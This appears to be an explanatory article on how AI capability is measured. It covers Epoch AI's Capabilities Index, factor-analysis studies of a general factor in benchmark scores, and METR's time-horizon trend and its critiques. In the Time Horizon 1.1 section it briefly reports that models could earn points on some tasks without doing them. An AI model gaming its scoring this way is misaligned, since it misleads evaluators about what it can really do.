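Correcting for benchmark errors can change a score substantially. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the easier tiers and 40% for the top tier. The highest possible score on the easier tiers was therefore 57%, and dividing GPT-5's 25% by that maximum raises it to 44%. GPT-5 had seemed well below the benchmark's difficulty, but its corrected score is close to the halfway point. This correction accounts only for errors that somebody has found.

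The scale also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but testers often publish only a total, so Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks. This lets them include many more tests, but splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the fit without adding any questions. In the current ECI, the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath count as separate benchmarks, as do two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of using a computer. This gives these kinds of task more weight than a single entry each would.

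Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one major AI company had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some reassurance that such training does not explain the overall trend. But the comparison used only 9 benchmarks from the first group and 10 from the second, and publishing a result is only weak evidence that a company trained for the test. The comparison could have missed a moderate effect, or a large one confined to a few companies.

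### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

The ECI covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks at its launch and, according to Epoch AI, now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from public leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14. These 14 are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, that today's best models have saturated. They serve mainly to connect the models of 2023 with later ones, so selective reporting on them is more likely to distort the early part of the trend than the current ranking.

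In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its least-squares fitting method with a Bayesian one (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Least squares produces one best value for each capability, while a Bayesian method produces a range of values and estimates how plausible each one is, given the scores. Epoch AI starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely, so the scores largely determine the result. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

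The new method also treats errors in the scores more realistically. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight everywhere on the curve, but scores vary less when almost every task is too easy or too hard. In Epoch AI's current model, the standard deviation around an expected score $\mu$ is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level. If that level is 10 percentage points, scores typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, but by only 4.4 points around 95%.

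Epoch AI now fixes the scale using two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, rather than a single benchmark. It first fits the statistical model with difficulties averaging zero and slopes with a geometric mean of 1, then stretches and shifts the results so that these two models land on their fixed scores. They therefore have no error range, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

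Perfect scores are hard to place on the scale. On the logistic curve, a model would need infinite capability to have an expected score of exactly 100%, and the probability distribution in the new method does not allow such a score. Epoch AI therefore records 100% as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% on its own would put a model 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. Recording it as 99% would make that 22 points, and 99.99% would make it 44. A model's other scores limit the effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Even so, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice affects the index. As more benchmarks saturate, more scores will depend on how Epoch AI records perfect scores.

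The Bayesian method can put a probability on a ranking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities concern general capability as the index defines it, so they don't mean that Astra is almost certain to be better at a given job, such as software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was ahead. They also depend on the formula being right, so they leave out any error from describing a model with one number.

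When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest to calculate the ECI. This makes sense for estimating the most a model can do. However, the best setting may differ between benchmarks, so the ECI can combine results that no single setting would produce. The rule also favours models that testers have run more often. If four runs have the same true score and each has a standard error of 3 points, the highest result will be about 3 points too high on average.

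Each update recalculates the whole scale, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again. Switching to the Bayesian method shifted scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's article to 169 in *The Epoch Brief*, a change equal to more than two months of progress at the recent rate. ECI values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

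According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first **reasoning models**, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, so one unit is worth roughly 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year. This is similar to Epoch AI's 14, although their data begin in 2023 and so include more than a year of progress before reasoning models.

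Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above Astra. A line starting at o1-mini's 136.6 and rising 14 points a year reaches about 167 by the same date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of it. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

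## How much of a model's performance one number captures

The ECI describes each model with one number. This works only if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, which they usually do. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and measured how similarly each pair ranked the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore usually predicts its rank on a benchmark in another field almost as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same field.

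These figures don't show how much of a model's performance one number would capture, or why the tests agree. Psychologists have asked the same questions about human intelligence tests for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to AI.

### From correlations to factors

**Factor analysis** looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain a table of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the models that score well on one test also score well on the other. Suppose a large group of models takes three mathematics tests and three programming tests, with these correlations:

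| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maths 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maths 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Code 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Code 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Code 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly. One is a **general factor**, the part of performance that all six tests share. Each test has a **loading** of 0.9 on it, which is the test's correlation with the factor. The other factor separates the two fields, with loadings of 0.3 for mathematics and −0.3 for programming. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results:

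$$\text{same field: } 0.9^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.90 \qquad \text{different fields: } 0.9^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.72$$

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance, or variation in scores, that a factor explains. Here the general factor explains 81% of each test's variance and the other factor explains 9%. The remaining 10% is unique to the test and includes random error. The general factor's **share of common variance** leaves out that unique part, so it is 81/90, or 90%. Its share of the *total* variance is 81%. Studies report both kinds of percentage, which are easy to confuse.

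Replacing the two factors with a "mathematics skill" and a "programming skill" reproduces the correlations in the table equally well. The mathematics tests load 0.85 on the mathematics skill and the programming tests load 0.42, and these loadings are reversed for the programming skill. Each skill accounts for half of the common variance, so there is no longer a dominant general factor. Statisticians call this change of description a **rotation**. Because of rotation, one study can report a dominant general ability and another can report several distinct skills from very similar data.

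Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. Most rules use the table's **eigenvalues**, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction and add up to the number of tests. Here they are 4.96, 0.64 and four of 0.10. Kaiser's rule keeps eigenvalues above 1, so it keeps one factor. A rule that adds factors until they cover 85% of the total variance keeps two, because the first covers only 83%. **Parallel analysis** keeps an eigenvalue only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Here it also keeps one. Two of these three rules would therefore discard the difference between mathematics and programming, even though it is visible in the table.

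### Three factors, two, five or eight

Studies disagree about the number of factors, partly for these reasons. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and they kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The fit was poor by the usual standards, which they had expected with so few models.

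A year later, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They also found a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated with the models' size, measured by their number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Bigger models tend to do better at most things, which can make test scores correlate even if nothing else connects them. Kearns therefore estimated how each score rises with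 size and correlated the parts of the scores that size didn't explain. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but the results support a weaker claim. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the dominant factor splits up, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But an analysis without size gives almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Both analyses stretch the scores near the floor and ceiling, much as the ECI's logistic curve does. This change of scale split up the dominant factor, and allowing for size made little difference.

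In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which they call skills. These include long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors barely changed when the researchers removed any one task or a random 30% of the models. But some factors are only weakly related to any task. No task loads above 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task.

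Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the 13 models they could compare, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A simple average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86. The eight skill scores may be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but their average was no better at predicting which model people prefer overall.

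| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | A balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures based on theories of human ability | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8 |

Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the only correct number of factors. The number also depends on sample size. Parallel analysis will keep smaller factors in a larger sample, because chance patterns are weaker in data from thousands of models than in data from a hundred.

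### Newer models are better at almost everything

Developers often don't publish the size of frontier models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release date instead. The data come from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had enough results for 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had all twelve scores, and the main results are based on those.

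Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work or the use of software tools. One is GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that the academic ones don't, and fixed four hypotheses before collecting the data.

All twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, whereas random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second largest was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both kept one factor. By the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore do not form a separate factor. Another common criterion would have kept four factors.

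If an analysis extracts only one factor, that factor's share of common variance is 100% by definition. Zhu therefore extracted three to calculate the share. Their squared loadings added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32:

$$\frac{7.79}{7.79 + 2.34 + 0.32} = 74.5\%$$

The general factor is clearly large, but the exact percentage depends on the choice of three factors, a number that none of the rules recommended, and on what counts as a separate model. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share was 90.2%.

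Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). Zhu then removed the straight-line trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with a drop twice the estimate.

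Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reports that the result fell just short of that. But Zhu acknowledges that the threshold came from misreading Kearns's 72% and 41% as the effect of allowing for size. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

The link with release date matters because things that increase over the same period will correlate even if they are otherwise barely related. Among children aged five to twelve, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Among eight-year-olds, foot size is little help in finding the best readers. Similarly, some of the apparent generality of AI models may come from comparing old models with new ones that are better at everything. That improvement is real, and Zhu does not treat it as noise, but it does not help in choosing between two models of the same age.

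To see how much this could matter, suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.79 and release date explains half the variation in each. The correlation among models released at the same time would then be

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.58$$

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model that scores higher on one test would also score higher on the other in 79% of pairs of models drawn from the whole group, but in only 70% of pairs released together.

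Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

A single number is therefore a good summary of the difference between a 2024 model and a 2026 one. Someone choosing between models released within a few months of each other needs their scores on individual tests as well.

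### Whether several numbers predict better than one

Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts a model's scores. Zhu hid the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven, checking the predictions on models left out of the fitting. A simple average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores.

That is a strong result for such a crude summary, but it leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an error that large could move a model from the middle of the group to above two thirds of it.

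Zhu combined three factors using ridge regression, a linear method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. This did slightly better than the average, explaining 81% of the variance and reducing the typical error to 0.43. The improvement was too consistent to be easily explained by chance, though the evidence was inconclusive for one of the four economic benchmarks. Most of the other eight benchmarks also became easier to predict, so the additional factors seem to capture something about the whole set of tests rather than something specific to economic work.

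With tree-based methods, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the simple average did, the opposite of the linear result. These methods sort models into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a score is above some threshold. The linear result is more credible because the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average alone, and because 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. Still, the advantage of using several numbers is small enough to depend on the method.

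The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, but on its own it explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the simple average did. Zhu notes that the data don't firmly determine this factor's direction, so small changes in the calculation can shift it. At least for these benchmarks, the simple average is the safer measure of general performance.

One of Zhu's two tests finds no separate economic factor, and the other finds that more factors help. These results are compatible because the tests have different standards of evidence. In the example with six tests, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both discard the factor that separates mathematics from programming, even though it would help predict a model's score on a fourth mathematics test.

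When Zhu tested prediction by hiding one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven predictors, so it remains unclear how well academic tests alone would predict the economic benchmarks.

### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one pattern that remains after accounting for general capability. It uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that does not set aside the variance unique to each test. The first component of the data behind the ECI captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It contrasted tests of office work and computer use with vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

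The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which weakens this evidence because it could exaggerate similarities between models from the same company. But a similar contrast appeared in late 2026 between Astra's mathematics and Fable 5.1's software engineering.

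Epoch AI uses the pattern to consider why the general factor exists. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are many and unrelated, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Testing models on a kind of task that no developer had trained for would show the difference, because only in a deep world is there reason to expect a model with a high index to do well.

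Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence, using over 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures behind these answers and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. Larger models scored reliably higher on the general factor. Kearns used the same leaderboard and took this link with size as a reason to doubt the factor, whereas Hardy and colleagues consider the factor real and stable. The link with size is compatible with a real general factor, because if larger models are better at many things, size helps explain why the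 factor exists.

Some of the specific factors behaved differently. The instruction-following factor was almost unrelated to model size, but it was much higher in models tuned to follow instructions. These tuned models also had lower values on the factor for MuSR, a test of what Hardy and colleagues call "soft reasoning". They suggest there may be a trade-off, though their data cannot show that the tuning caused the difference. If there is a trade-off, an average score could hide it, because a gain on one test would offset a loss on the other.

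Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models on the general factor, after adjusting for features such as who had submitted them. About 90% of the models in the top tenth of the original leaderboard stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A single number therefore reliably identified a group of strong models, but not the best one. Many entries were modified copies of the same few models, so the leading commercial models may be easier to tell apart.

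### Why a general factor does not make models like people

People's test results also have a general factor. According to Ilić and Gignac, human scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Both figures are lower than those they found for language models, which might suggest that models have more of the same kind of general intelligence that people have.

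But a correlation describes differences within a group, so it depends on which models or people are included. The models ranged from small and old to large and new. A human sample that ran from toddlers to adults would also produce very high correlations. As Kearns points out, companies may also hold back models that do badly in their own tests, a kind of selection that has no equivalent for people.

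A general factor can also arise in different ways. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether theirs reflects intelligence or what the models have learned to do (achievement). They sorted their tests into four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit well, and specialised knowledge merged with reading and writing. Maimon and colleagues describe their use of factor analysis as a mathematical analogy with human testing, not a cognitive one.

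Even if models and people had the same set of factors, this would not show that they find the same things easy, because correlations do not depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on test A, and 5%, 10% and 15% on test B. The correlation is a perfect 1, and one number per model captures all the variation in their scores. If most people score 40% on A and 95% on B, all three models are better than most people at A and far worse at B. The general factor correctly predicts that the best model at A will also be the best at B, but it does not show that a model that beats people at A will match them at B.

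## Human completion time as a unit of difficulty across domains

The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, uses hours of skilled human work as the unit of task difficulty. Unlike a scale built only from AI scores, it can therefore reflect which tasks people find hard. The unit is useful only if the human times are accurate and tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

### From human time to a success rate

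METR runs each model several times on tasks with known human times and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If $h$ is the model's time horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \sigma(\beta\,[\log_2 h - \log_2 t])$$

This is the same curve that the ECI uses, with $\log_2 h$ as the capability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

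A base-2 logarithm rises by one with each doubling. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's original data. A 50-minute task is one doubling below the horizon, so the chance of success is $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 65%. A 200-minute task is one doubling above it, so the chance is about 35%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

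Other curves are possible. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Toby Ord has pointed out that if a task is a chain of steps and the model has to get every step right, its chance of success should fall exponentially with the task's length. The table compares the two curves for a horizon of 100 minutes.

| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk of failure per minute |
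|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 50 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 35% | 25% |
| 400 minutes | 23% | 6% |
| 800 minutes | 14% | 0.4% |

For tasks within a factor of two of the horizon, the curves are fairly close. At eight times the horizon, one curve predicts success on about one task in seven and the other on one in 256. A time horizon therefore predicts success much better on tasks of about that length than on much longer ones.

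Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. If only task length and luck mattered, a model's runs on a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%, so other features of a task matter a great deal.

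### How METR measures human time

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that using ordinary means would raise the average times by about 25%, as in this example.

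These times show how long newcomers take, since the people METR hires have no more background on a task than the AI does. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

A task also has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

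METR leaves failed attempts out when it averages human completion times. This could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who give up may be those who would have taken longest. Kwa defends the choice, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

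According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026. For these tasks, METR relies mainly on experts' estimates.

### METR's results since March 2025

In the original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly involving software or AI research, that take people between one second and 16 hours. They found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

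In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 others, often because their instructions were confusing or because models could earn points without doing the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The new tasks left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent growth look faster.

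| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 are so similar partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their original estimates.

Recent growth looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between these two models therefore grew from 4.0 doublings on the original suite to 5.9 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, which had a smaller effect.

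The new suite also soon became too easy for the best models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did less well.

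Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the time horizon of frontier models, measured by how long tasks take people, doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings above the 320-minute horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, and at that rate those doublings would take between ten and eleven months.

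A doubling time of 3.6 months fits the pace that METR had already found and is not evidence of a further acceleration. It is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent figures for Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It looks like a small acceleration in both news reports because they describe the earlier doubling time as about four months. That was the original paper's tentative figure for 2024, and its main result was seven months.

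METR also has a broader measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI). The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that METR researchers found no break in either the MCI or the ECI trend in early 2026. They had reason to look for one because OpenAI's models had begun to improve much faster at predicting text from the company's own code.

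### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To estimate a model's ability precisely, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show the upper limit of its ability.

Horizon estimates become less precise when a model solves nearly all the tasks in a suite. As a simplified example, suppose a suite has 31 tasks of exactly eight hours each, and the slope is 0.6. A model that solves 15 of them has a horizon of 7.4 hours, and one more success raises it to 8.6 hours. A model that solves 28 has a horizon of 106 hours, and one more success raises it to 176 hours.

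The slope also matters more for the stronger model. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the estimate for 28 successes would fall from 106 hours to 55, while the estimates for 15 and 16 successes would hardly change. A score near 50% places the horizon within the range of task lengths tested, but the estimate for a score near 100% depends on how the curve continues beyond the longest task.

METR's confidence intervals follow this pattern. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the upper end of o3's interval is 1.7 times its estimate of 121 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite. After METR added more long tasks, it fell to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 has an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that there are few very long tasks,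 and that their human times are more often guesses. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR also stressed how noisy the result was.

Judging by its interval alone, Opus 4.6 could be no better than Opus 4.5, whose estimate was 5.3 hours. But the two models attempted many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would shift both estimates in the same direction. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

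Even imprecise measurements can show that a forecast was too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding roughly 40 hours. By early March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. A horizon of a working week in November would be at about the top of the range she had thought likely.

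### How much the trend depends on a few tasks

Most readers of METR's chart look at the newest points, which rest on few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, shash42 points out that the best horizons of that year lay between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but on none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes, though the model had succeeded on more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks.

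The post also argues that companies could easily raise their models' horizons, because METR had published descriptions of many of the tasks. A company that trained its model on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems would improve its result, perhaps without intending to. shash42 also reproduced the exponential trend from each model's average score alone, using the same slope for every model, which suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond the average score.

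A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and got a similar trend using a different curve. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores rising at a roughly steady rate. A gain of a few points therefore multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human time, by a constant factor.

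Another commenter saw this conversion as the weak point. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 66%. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's, but few users would have said it was two or three times as good. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a time horizon three times as long doesn't necessarily mean three times the ability.

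Kwa agrees that people overstate the precision of individual horizons, but replies that the paper's main result was the slope of the long-run trend, which can be accurate even when individual points are not. Human completion times for the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, and when METR added random errors to them, the results hardly changed.

A line between two points shows how much an error in the last horizon estimate affects the doubling time. If the best horizon was 2 seconds in early 2019 and 320 minutes in late 2025, it doubled 13.2 times in 81 months, or once every 6.1 months. If the true horizon in 2025 was half or twice the estimate, the doubling time changes only to 6.6 or 5.7 months. Over just the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320, the doubling time is 3.7 months, but the same error in the last point could make it 6.4 or 2.6 months. Kwa's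 reply is therefore convincing for the trend since 2019 but much less so for growth within a single year, which was the period shash42 had criticised.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports Kwa on random errors. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons were less stable, and would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were too high or too low by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Such an error would shift every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate.

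Errors that affect only long tasks are more serious. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most long tasks have only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. The public data can't settle whether this happened.

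Training on similar tasks is also a source of systematic error, so averaging over more tasks won't remove it. Kwa acknowledges that developers can train on almost any task that can be scored automatically, which makes it hard to build a suite that doesn't overstate performance on ordinary work. If such training became more common over time, it would make the trend steeper.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though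 both are tenfold increases.

This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success rates. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, and after rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nobody knows whether the relation stays straight for tasks that take people weeks, and it could flatten again.

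### Time horizons outside software

METR's cross-domain study of July 2025 examined whether other fields followed the same trend by combining published AI scores on nine existing benchmarks with human completion times. Its results describe the models of mid-2025.

| Kind of task | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
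| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | METR used a different method | 0.6 doublings a year |

Horizons showed no clear signs of slower-than-exponential growth in any domain, but their growth rates differed a lot. The horizon for Mock AIME's mathematics problems doubled about every three months, compared with about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system.

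These results are less reliable than METR's software measurements. Many of the benchmarks had only a total score for each model, which is not enough to find both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the total score. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the actual slope is much steeper, so this method would have made the best models' horizons far too long. METR avoided this error because it had separate LiveCodeBench scores for easy, medium and hard questions.

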